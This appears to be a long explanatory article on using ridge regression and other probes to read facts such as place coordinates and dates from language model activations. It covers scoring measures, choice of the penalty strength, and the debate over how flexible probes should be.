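# Ridge regression and other probes for reading world knowledge from language models, and how the choice of probe affects conclusions

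## What a probe is and what it is used to show

A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. In work on language models, the property is often a fact about the world, such as the latitude of a city or the year in which a person died. If the probe predicts well for names it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the language model represents the fact in some form. The most common probe for numerical facts is ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The choice of probe can change both the score and the conclusion that a study draws from it.

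Interest in probing comes from a dispute about what language models learn. Their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next piece of text, so they might learn only correlations between words, or something closer to a model of the world that the text describes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested the second possibility by trying to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. Much of the later work on world knowledge copies or challenges their experiment.

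### One probing experiment, step by step

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

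The researcher runs a place name, such as "Los Angeles", through the model, alone or after a short prompt, and saves the activation of the name's last token at every layer. Most names span several tokens, and information flows only forwards through the text, so no earlier position has access to the whole name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that 97% of the names in these studies take more than one token in Pythia, another family of open models. Doing this for 39,585 place names gives, for each layer of Llama-2-7B, a table with 39,585 rows and 4,096 columns. A second table holds the true latitude and longitude of each place.

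The researcher then splits the places into a training set and a test set and fits the probe on the training set. A linear probe for latitude is a weighted sum:

predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b

Here a₁ to a₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the activation. Fitting means finding weights w and a constant b that bring the predictions close to the true latitudes, and longitude has its own weights. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probes by ridge regression. The last step is to compare predictions with the true coordinates of the test places, which must be kept out of the fitting because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise much of its training data.

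The language model stays frozen throughout. Alain and Bengio (2016) named probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without affecting it.

### The six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, three for space and three for time.

| Dataset | Entries | Target | Examples |
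|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Los Angeles, Caspian Sea |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park, Riverside County |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra, Carl Sagan |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
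| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" |

Some details of how the datasets were built affect what a probe can pick up. The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include only those whose English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views over three years. The set therefore leans towards the English-speaking world, and Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it contains far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. About a quarter of the names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County", because otherwise the last token would have been the name of the state and the probe could have relied on that alone. They also kept all works by the same artist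 together in either the training or the test data, and did the same for New York buildings in the same complex.

Studies from 2026 still use these datasets. Barenholtz uses the world places and historical figures with the original split, and gets scores close to the published ones for Llama-2-7B. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-analyses the three sets of places. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) filters the world set down to heavily viewed populated places. Using the same data lets readers compare probes across papers, but any quirks in the data can affect all of the results.

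### How researchers score a probe

Most studies report R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain on held-out items:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always guesses the mean, and negative for one that does worse than that. Spearman correlation compares the ranking by predicted value with the ranking by true value, ignoring the size of the predictions. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

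Spearman correlation and R² can disagree badly. Suppose a probe predicts the latitudes of Quito (0°), Bangkok (14°), Cairo (30°), Paris (49°) and Helsinki (60°) as 25, 39, 55, 74 and 85, each 25 degrees too far north. The order is right, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 3,125, while the squared distances of the true latitudes from their mean add up to about 2,415, so R² is 1 − 3,125/2,415, or −0.29. A probe that bunches the same cities at 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 also gets the order right, but its R² is only 0.24.

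A milder version of this gap appears in real activations. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on only the few directions along which the activations vary most, then added more. As they did, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They concluded that a few directions are enough to put places and dates in roughly the right order, and that the probe needs its many other weights to convert this order into degrees or years.

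Their third measure, proximity error, accounts for crowding, because an error of 500 km is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The score for Paris is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to the true location of Paris than its own predicted position is. Zero is the best score, and random predictions average 0.5. In the example with the 25-degree shift, the predictions for Quito, Bangkok and Cairo are all closer to the true location of Paris than the prediction for Paris is.

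Garg argues that a raw R² has no fixed meaning, because the letter sequences in a place's name already partly predict its location. Garg proposes reporting each score next to the score obtained from such simple inputs.

### Families of probes

A probe family is a set of functions together with the rule for fitting one of them to the data.

| Probe family | What it can express |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (OLS) | Any weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with no limit on the weights |
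| Ridge regression | The same weighted sums, with a penalty that keeps all the weights small |
| Lasso | The same weighted sums, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero |
| Partial least squares (PLS) | A weighted sum built from a few directions that covary strongly with the target |
| Difference of means | Position along one line, from the average of one class to the average of another |
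| MLP (small neural network) | Curved functions, in which the effect of one number can depend on the others |
| Kernel | Curved functions built from an item's similarity to the training items |
| Periodic | Position on a circle, such as a month of the year, through a sine and a cosine |

OLS, ridge, lasso and PLS all produce a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Because each activation has thousands of correlated numbers, many different weighted sums fit the training data about equally well, and the fitting method determines which one the probe uses. Two linear probes can therefore have similar scores but quite different weights.

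A difference-of-means probe needs hardly any data. Feuerstein and colleagues choose a few pairs of places at opposite extremes, subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and add up the differences to get an axis. They then rank all other places by how closely their vectors align with it. The result has no units, so they score it mainly by rank correlation. (They work with the final output vectors of commercial embedding models, since internal activations are not available through those companies' interfaces.)

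Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units. On Llama-2-7B it has about a million weights, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe of latitude and longitude, but it improved R² very little.

### Earlier work

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a neuroscience method in which researchers apply linear classifiers to brain scans to work out what information a person's brain represents at a given moment. Alain and Bengio applied a similar procedure to image-recognition networks, attaching a linear classifier to each layer to predict the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, the classifier's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. They also probed a small network for recognising handwritten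 digits before any training, when its weights were still random. Its layers still reduced the error from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score doesn't prove that training put the information there.

Researchers first used regression to predict facts about the world from static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur around it. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, trained logistic regressions to predict hundreds of attributes, including GDP, fertility rate and coordinates, from the vectors of 260 countries and 1,645 cities. Distances between cities computed from the predicted coordinates correlated at 0.88 with the real distances. The regressions predicted numeric ISO country codes, which follow roughly alphabetical order, worse than a baseline that always guesses the mean, but they predicted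 telephone calling codes well because those follow geography. A probe can therefore succeed on a target that the vectors encode only through something correlated with it.

Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a linear map with a ridge penalty on 124 cities and used it to place 316 others on the globe. With the best vectors, the predicted positions were off by 1,437 km on average, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. Many of the worst errors involved cities whose names are better known for referring to something else. Kobe was misplaced because of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and Bismarck because of the chancellor.

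Gupta and colleagues tried a penalty and found that their model did best without it. Konkol and colleagues considered one necessary because they had about as many vector dimensions as cities, so an unpenalised fit would have been very prone to overfitting.

### Five conclusions from a probe score

Papers often report that a model "represents" a fact when a probe can predict it. "Represents" can mean at least five different claims, which require different evidence.

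The weakest claim a probe is used to support is that the information is present. Alain and Bengio ask whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor. Taken strictly, this claim requires little, because a place name already identifies the place, and no layer can hold more information about the answer than the input did.

A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum is enough to recover it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person who needs to recognize the lion quickly can use only the photograph. Gurnee and Tegmark base their claim that space and time have linear representations on the small gap between their linear and MLP probes.

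Some researchers also claim that a model represents a feature with a particular geometry. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list reports of straight directions for latitude and longitude, circles for days of the week, and spirals for numbers in addition problems. They argue that such a claim is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. The probe limits which geometries a study can find, since a straight-line fit cannot by itself reveal a circle.

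Probes are also commonly used to show that one layer or model has more of the information than another. Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off, and that larger models score higher. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by training an MLP on five layers of each, and takes the lower error after location-specific training as a sign of more spatial structure. Such comparisons are fair only if the probe suits both sides equally. Barenholtz points out that R² tends to grow with the number of inputs to the probe, and so also compares transformer activations with 300-dimensional word vectors after reducing the activations to 300 dimensions.

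The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it produces its output. No prediction score can establish this, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, because a probe may pick up a pattern in the activations that has no effect on anything the model does later. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, therefore treat intervention as the proper test. In the activation for a person born in, say, the 1920s, they replace the component along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, then check whether the model's predicted decade of birth shifts toward the 1980s.

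## How ridge regression works and why it became the default

The statisticians Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced ridge regression in 1970 for data whose input columns are strongly correlated. The penalty strength λ sets how heavily the method penalises large weights, and changing λ can bring it close to several other probes.

### The objective and its solution

Let X be the table of activations, with n rows (one per name) and p columns (one per coordinate), and let y be the column of true values. Subtract the mean from every column of X and from y. Ridge regression then finds the weights w that minimise

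‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors on the training data, and the second is λ times the sum of squared weights. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λw = 0, and solving for w gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the OLS formula. The penalty leaves out the constant b, which only restores the means at the end.

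As *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains, XᵀX has eigenvalues close to zero when some columns of X nearly duplicate others, so inverting it produces very large numbers. The extra term in ridge regression fixes this by adding λ along the diagonal (the "ridge"), which raises every eigenvalue by λ and keeps the numbers in the inverse moderate.

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. If a researcher assumes, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ridge solution is the average weight vector after seeing the data. λ is then the variance of the noise in y divided by the variance expected of the weights. Hastie also gives a third way to get nearly the same probe, which is to make many copies of each activation, add random noise of variance λ/n to every coordinate, and run OLS with the targets unchanged. A ridge probe is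 therefore roughly the least-squares probe that predicts best when its inputs are noisy.

### Shrinkage along each direction

The singular value decomposition, X = UDVᵀ, shows what the penalty does to the fit. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. Each direction v has a singular value d, the matching diagonal entry of D. For centred data, these directions are the principal components, and d² is n times the variance of the activations along v. The matching column u of U lists every item's position along v, with the whole column rescaled to length one.

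Substituting this into the solution gives w = V(D² + λI)⁻¹DUᵀy, and multiplying by X gives the fitted values:

ŷ = Σ uⱼ · [dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ)] · ⟨uⱼ, y⟩

The product ⟨uⱼ, y⟩ measures how well the items' positions along direction j line up with the target. OLS uses each product unchanged, while ridge multiplies it by d²/(d² + λ). This factor is close to 1 along directions where the activations vary a lot and close to 0 where they hardly vary.

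Suppose two orthogonal features, one with d = 10 and one with d = 1, line up equally well with the target, with ⟨u, y⟩ = 5 for both. Ridge regression gives each feature a weight of 5d/(d² + λ).

| | λ = 0 (OLS) | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage factor, d = 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Shrinkage factor, d = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Weight, d = 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Weight, d = 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.05 |
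| Effective degrees of freedom | 2 | 1.49 | 0.51 |

OLS gives the low-variance feature ten times as much weight as the high-variance one, because a feature that varies less needs a larger weight to change the prediction by the same amount. With ridge regression at λ = 100, the high-variance feature instead has about five times the weight of the low-variance one.

The last row adds up the shrinkage factors to give the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of the probe's complexity. The fitted values are ŷ = Ry, where R = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ. The diagonal entry Rᵢᵢ is how much the prediction for item i changes when that item's true value changes by one unit, so the sum of the diagonal entries measures how closely the probe can follow its training data. This sum equals the sum of the shrinkage factors because R is U times the diagonal matrix of shrinkage factors times Uᵀ. For OLS with fewer coordinates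 than examples, it is p, the number of weights. A ridge probe with 4,096 weights can have far fewer effective degrees of freedom.

*The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2011) uses this quantity, plus one for the constant, to compare methods whose settings are on different scales. On a small dataset of ozone measurements, ridge, PLS and principal-component regression predicted about equally well. PLS needed fewer components than principal-component regression but used more degrees of freedom. With three components, it used more than ten, so a three-component PLS probe may be more flexible than the number of components suggests.

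Because d² is n times the variance, the shrinkage factor also equals variance/(variance + λ/n). The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the number of examples and the scale of the activations. In their experiment on birth years in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 names and chose λ = 10,000, which makes λ/n equal to 1.25. That penalty halves the fit along a direction with variance 1.25 and leaves the fit along the largest principal component, with a variance of 25,570, almost unchanged. With 800 names, the same λ would make λ/n ten times as large.

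### Why activations need a penalty

Activations vary very little along most directions. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small accidental covariance with it. Emneby and colleagues calculate how this affects the probe's weights. If the activations have standard deviation s along such a direction and the target has standard deviation 1, the accidental covariance is typically about s/√n. OLS divides it by the variance s², which gives a weight of about 1/(s√n). With 8,000 names, that is 0.011 for a direction with s = 1 but 1.1 for one with s = 0.01. Ridge divides by s² + λ/n instead, and at λ = 10,000 the weight for s = 0.01 falls to about 0.0001.

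Most directions in the Llama-2-7B activations are like these. Emneby and colleagues measured the covariance of all 4,096 principal components with birth year and found that 3,976 were within three standard errors of zero. The remaining 120 are about ten times as many as chance would produce, so there is real signal, but an unpenalised probe also fits the noise in the other 3,976.

OLS fits the training names more closely than ridge but predicts less accurately on new ones. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the data and scored them by mean squared error, with birth years rescaled to a variance of 1. OLS had an error of 0.05 on the training names and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while ridge had 0.27 and 0.28. R² therefore drops from about 0.95 to 0.62 for OLS, but only from 0.73 to 0.72 for ridge. This comparison probably understates how well ridge can predict, since the researchers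 chose λ for its effect in interventions rather than for its held-out error.

Most probing studies have fewer examples per coordinate than this, or only slightly more. The world places training set has about 31,700 names, which is nearly eight for every coordinate of Llama-2-7B but under four for each of the 8,192 coordinates of Llama-2-70B. Smaller studies have far more coordinates than examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) fits a ridge regression to 500 concept vectors of 5,376 numbers each. *The Advantages of Fresh Sketching for Ridge Regression* (2026) joins the activations of 20 layers into 102,400 features, with only 100 labelled examples.

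With more coordinates than examples, OLS has no unique solution because infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Software usually returns the one with the smallest weights, which is also the solution ridge approaches as λ goes to zero. This solution can predict reasonably well when coordinates greatly outnumber examples. It predicts worst when the two numbers are about equal, because the probe can then only just fit every training value, including the noise, and needs huge weights to do so. In a simulation with 100 training examples, Hastie increased the number of inputs from 10 to 271. The test error of the unpenalised fit rose to around 2,000 as the number of inputs neared 100, then fell, while ridge with a well-chosen λ had a fairly flat error throughout.

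One published probe is almost exactly at this point. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) use 4,000 training examples to predict the size of numbers in scientific papers from Mistral-7B's activations, which have 4,096 coordinates. They fixed λ at 1 and got an R² of 0.51, compared with more than 0.998 on synthetic prompts, for which they had twice as many training examples. They suggest that the score is lower because numbers in real papers play many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. A penalty too weak for this ratio of examples to coordinates could also have lowered the score, and it would take a run with larger values of λ to tell the two explanations apart.

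### Choosing the penalty strength

Training error is always lowest at λ = 0, so researchers need data that the probe was not fitted on to choose λ. The common method in statistics is K-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into K parts, usually five or ten. For each candidate λ, the researcher tests on each part a probe fitted on the others, then keeps the λ with the lowest total error.

Leave-one-out cross-validation takes this to the extreme by leaving out a single item at a time. For most methods this would require n separate fits, but ridge regression needs only one. Let y* be the prediction for item i from a probe fitted without it. If someone put the item back with y* as its true value, the fit would not change, because the item would add no error. The prediction for item i would still be y*. But predictions are linear in the true values, so swapping the real value yᵢ for y*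 changes the ordinary prediction ŷᵢ by Rᵢᵢ(y* − yᵢ). Therefore y* = ŷᵢ + Rᵢᵢ(y* − yᵢ), and rearranging gives

yᵢ − y* = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Rᵢᵢ)

Each leave-one-out error is the training error for that example divided by 1 − Rᵢᵢ. Generalised cross-validation simplifies this by replacing each Rᵢᵢ with the average of all the Rᵢᵢ, which is the effective degrees of freedom divided by n.

The shortcut accurately predicts the failure of OLS described above. In that experiment, OLS had 4,096 degrees of freedom and 6,400 training names, so the average Rᵢᵢ was 0.64. Dividing the training error of 0.05 by (1 − 0.64)² gives an expected error of 0.39 on new names, and Emneby and colleagues measured 0.38.

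Trying many values of λ also takes little computation. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) points out that most of the computation is one singular value decomposition, after which solving for each further λ takes a number of steps proportional only to the number of directions. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) use the Bayesian reading and repeatedly adjust λ to make the observed data as probable as possible, instead of choosing from a list of candidates.

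Leave-one-out has two weaknesses for probing. First, *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) notes that it minimises a weighted version of the training errors, and the formula gives more weight to items with a large Rᵢᵢ, which are those with unusual activations. Second, it leaves out items one by one, even when they belong together. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out in all their experiments. When the procedure leaves out one song, other songs by the same artist remain in the fit, so it can favour a λ that is too small for artists the probe has never seen. The same applies to their tests on a country absent from the training data, where λ is chosen using places in the countries that remain. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, avoids this in its sensitivity check by keeping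 all items from one scenario in the same fold.

The candidate values differ widely between studies. The table includes those in *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which applies ridge to similarity scores between words, and the default settings of scikit-learn's *RidgeCV*, a widely used Python tool.

| Study or tool | Method | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Barenholtz | Generalised cross-validation | 20 values from 10⁻² to 10³; 29 values up to 10⁵ for transformer activations |
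| Schiekiera and colleagues | Five-fold | 15 values from 10⁻² to 10⁶ |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Three-fold, inside an outer five-fold test | 25 values from 10⁻² to 10⁸ |
| *The Advantages of Fresh Sketching for Ridge Regression* | Five-fold | 25 values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸ |
| *Same Evidence, Different Target* | Fixed in advance | 100; sensitivity check from 0.1 to 1,000 |
| Yuchi and colleagues | Fixed | 1 |
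| scikit-learn default | Leave-one-out | 0.1, 1 and 10 |

If the best λ is the largest one on the candidate list, the true optimum may be larger still. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* selected a λ of about 14.7 million, the third-highest of its 25 values, in every outer fold. The default list in scikit-learn stops at 10, more than a million times lower, and would have produced a probe with almost no effective penalty and no sign of a problem.

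A list of λ values that is too short can also distort comparisons between layers or models. Activations usually grow in size with depth, so later layers may need a larger λ than earlier ones. If the list is long enough only for the early layers, it can lower R² in the late layers, which can be mistaken for the model losing information. Reporting the selected λ and extending the list until the best value is no longer at either end avoids this problem. If the error keeps falling however large λ becomes, the predictions are shrinking towards the mean, which suggests that the probe has found no usable linear signal.

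Fixing λ in advance, as *Same Evidence, Different Target* does, prevents one condition from benefiting from better tuning than another. But the same λ has less effect on large activations than on small ones, so the comparison is fair only if the inputs are on similar scales. The paper rescales its inputs, which removes most of the problem.

### From OLS to the difference of means

As λ approaches zero, ridge regression becomes OLS. As λ grows, it approaches a different simple method. Once λ is much larger than every d², the matrix XᵀX + λI is nearly λI, and the solution becomes

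w ≈ Xᵀy / λ

Each entry of Xᵀy is n times the covariance of one coordinate with the target. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the covariance direction, which is also the first component of PLS. In the two-feature example, the ratio of the high-variance feature's weight to the other's is 1 to 10 at λ = 0, about 5 to 1 at λ = 100, and 10 to 1 in the limit. Emneby and colleagues add that a high-variance direction with no covariance with the target still gets no weight, so a very large λ does not simply select whatever varies most.

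For a yes-or-no target, this limit is the difference-of-means direction. Let a share π of the items have y = 1, with mean activation μ₁, and the rest have y = 0, with mean μ₀. The covariance of the activations with y is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

πμ₁ − π[πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀] = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is μ₁ − μ₀ times a constant, so a heavily penalised ridge probe for two classes points in the same direction as the difference of means.

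For two classes, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is at the other end. This classical method takes the difference of means and corrects it for the spread of activations within each class. *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) gives its penalised form as a multiple of (λI + C)⁻¹μ, where C is the covariance matrix and μ points from one class towards the other. The correction applies in full when λ = 0 and disappears as λ becomes large. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) varies λ to define a continuous family of directions between LDA and the difference of means. Logistic regression, the usual probe for yes-or-no questions, belongs at the LDA end if the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance.

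The distance between the two ends depends on the activations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that with a ridge term the LDA and difference-of-means directions become strongly correlated, as long as the spread within classes isn't extremely uneven across directions. Real activations may not meet that condition. In the birth-year experiment, the variance of the activations was about 6,700 times as large along the top principal component as along the ridge direction. When the variance is that uneven, a probe with a modest λ is still far from the difference of means.

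Weak and strong penalties also suit different scores. As λ grows, all predictions shrink towards the mean and R² falls to zero, but the ranking of the items settles into the order given by the covariance direction. A study that scores by rank correlation can therefore use a very strong penalty, or a plain difference of vectors, but one that scores by R² cannot. Two papers that report "ridge regression" may have used quite different probes if one chose λ = 1 and the other λ = 10⁷. The difference matters most for researchers who then use the weights' direction to change the model's behaviour.

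### Scaling, centring and shared penalties

If a researcher multiplies one coordinate of every activation by 10, OLS divides that coordinate's weight by 10 and its predictions stay the same. Ridge regression's predictions change, even though the activations contain the same information, because the smaller weight adds less to the penalty. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, multiplying the low-variance feature by 10 raises its d from 1 to 10 and its shrinkage factor from 0.50 to 0.99. Rotating the activations doesn't change ridge regression's predictions, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. Some other probe families are unaffected by any invertible linear change to the activations.

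Many researchers therefore standardise, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for penalised logistic probes, standardises so that a few high-variance coordinates do not dominate the choice of λ. It computes the means and standard deviations from the training data only, to keep information about the test items out of the probe. It also chooses a separate λ for every combination of model, layer and concept.

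Ridge regression in effect assumes that directions with little variance are mostly noise, but standardising enlarges the coordinates with the least variance, because it divides each one by its standard deviation. This exposes the probe to more noise if those coordinates are noise, and helps it find the fact if the model stores it there. Emneby and colleagues only centre their activations. Either choice can affect the results, so a result that appears only under one of them needs more support.

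Centring the activations matters less if the probe has an unpenalised constant, because the constant absorbs any shift in them. Without the constant, the probe has to produce the average latitude or year from its weights, and the penalty pulls the predictions towards zero instead of towards the mean.

Centring can matter a lot in other parts of a study, though. Schiekiera and colleagues asked whether the word associations that a model gives in psychological experiments reflect its internal activations. For eight models and 5,000 nouns, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of words, then used ridge regression to predict these values from five other similarity scores. Two of the five came from the model's own word associations, and the rest came from other language models and word vectors. The average R² of the full regression model was 0.587 when the activations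 were centred before computing the similarities, and 0.503 when they were not.

Centring changed what the regression predicted, but its inputs were always the same kind of similarity scores. The two R² values therefore describe different targets and do not measure how sensitive ridge regression is to uncentred inputs. Activations from one layer tend to share a large common component, which makes all pairs of words look alike, and subtracting the mean exposes the differences between them. Centring also affected one of the study's conclusions. Adding the associations that a model gave when choosing from a fixed list raised R² by 0.022 with centring but by only 0.004 without it.

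When a probe predicts several targets, scikit-learn chooses a single λ for all of them unless the user asks for separate ones. With latitude and longitude in degrees, longitude covers twice the range and usually contributes more to the total squared error, so it has more influence on the shared λ. Units affect R² only through this choice, because with λ fixed, changing a target's units just rescales its predictions. Choosing λ separately for each target, or rescaling both targets to the same variance, removes the effect.

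### Reasons for the default

The strongest statistical reason for using ridge regression is stability, since a penalty reduces the error on new items when there are thousands of correlated coordinates. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemical properties in a model of molecules, uses OLS for its main results because it also needs a direction for steering, but even it notes that ridge often performs well and reliably in high dimensions. Ridge also shares weight among correlated coordinates. If two columns are identical, it gives them equal weights, whereas lasso tends to keep one of a correlated group and drop the rest. Hastie gives the example of classifying documents, where synonyms cause problems for methods that select variables, and ridge works better because it keeps them all. A fact that a model spreads over many coordinates is a similar case.

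Low capacity is another, weaker statistical reason to use ridge regression. A linear probe cannot compute a complicated function by itself, so a good score is stronger evidence about the activations than the same score from a large neural network would be. But a ridge probe can still memorise some of its training data, because the penalty only reduces its capacity to do so.

Ridge regression also became the default for practical reasons. Its closed form gives the same answer every time, with no random starting point, learning rate or stopping rule to report, and λ is the only number to tune. It is also fast, which matters because probing studies fit so many probes. The three Llama-2 models have 152 layers in total, so fitting one probe per layer for each of the six datasets takes 912 probes. None of these reasons is evidence that a model stores facts in a form that suits ridge regression.

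The last reason is convention. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the world places experiment to many smaller models in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, and they say they used ridge to follow Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz likewise keeps the decoder of each original study, so that differences in score come from the representations and not from the probe. Reusing a probe is sound for a comparison, but each new study then has the original probe's limitations. Not every study follows the convention. Emneby and colleagues cite one earlier study of numeric facts that used PLS and another, of a small transformer, that used no penalty.

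Adopting a probe from earlier work can also weaken a control experiment that uses it. Godey and colleagues found that larger models scored higher and wanted to rule out that this was only because their activations have more coordinates. They joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubles the number of coordinates without adding information, and scores became slightly worse. But ridge regression splits the weight equally between identical columns, which halves the sum of squared weights, so duplicating every coordinate is exactly equivalent to halving λ. The test therefore shows the effect of a weaker penalty and gives little evidence about the effect of adding distinct coordinates. Reducing all representations to the same number of principal components, as Barenholtz does, addresses that question more directly.

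## Theoretical arguments about how flexible a probe should be

Many researchers prefer linear probes such as ridge regression because a more flexible probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Others reply that a limited probe misses information that the model contains. The debate began with probes for grammar, which assign labels such as "noun" and "verb", but the same arguments apply to probes for latitudes and dates.

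### The case for simple probes

Suppose a model's activations hold the width and height of a rectangle, but the model never multiplies them. A neural network probe trained on enough examples can learn to multiply them and so predict the area almost perfectly. Its score shows that the activations contain enough information to calculate the area, but gives no evidence that the model calculated it.

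Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the argument general. If a representation loses no information about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They therefore designed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads a word's activation in ELMo, an early language model, and chooses one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then define

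selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its capacity. The choice between probes was harder on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The MLP reached 92.3% on this task, against 89.0% for the simplest probe that takes pairs of words, but it scored 93.0% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that simple probes cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure,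 so an MLP is sometimes the better choice despite its lower selectivity.

They also tried to make the flexible probes more selective. Smaller hidden layers and less training data on the tagging task both helped. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights as ridge regression does, helped only at some strengths. Dropout, then the most popular method, mostly failed. Regularising a probe until its training and test scores agree is therefore not enough to make it selective. This also applies to ridge regression, because cross-validation chooses λ only to minimise prediction error.

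Control tasks remain a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the same way, by giving each distinct word a random part of speech. But the method does not transfer directly to world knowledge. A probe can succeed on a control task only for words it saw in training, and in the world places dataset every test place is new. If each place were given a random latitude, ridge regression and an MLP would both get an R² of about zero or less, and selectivity would add no information beyond the ordinary score. A useful control would have to attach the random values to something that training and test places share, such as a word in the name or a country.

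Researchers also learn little from random-label controls when a probe can barely memorise. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes difference-of-means directions from one dataset and scores them on another without refitting. It compares these scores with those from two controls, random directions and random labels. It measures each difference relative to the spread of that control's scores, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

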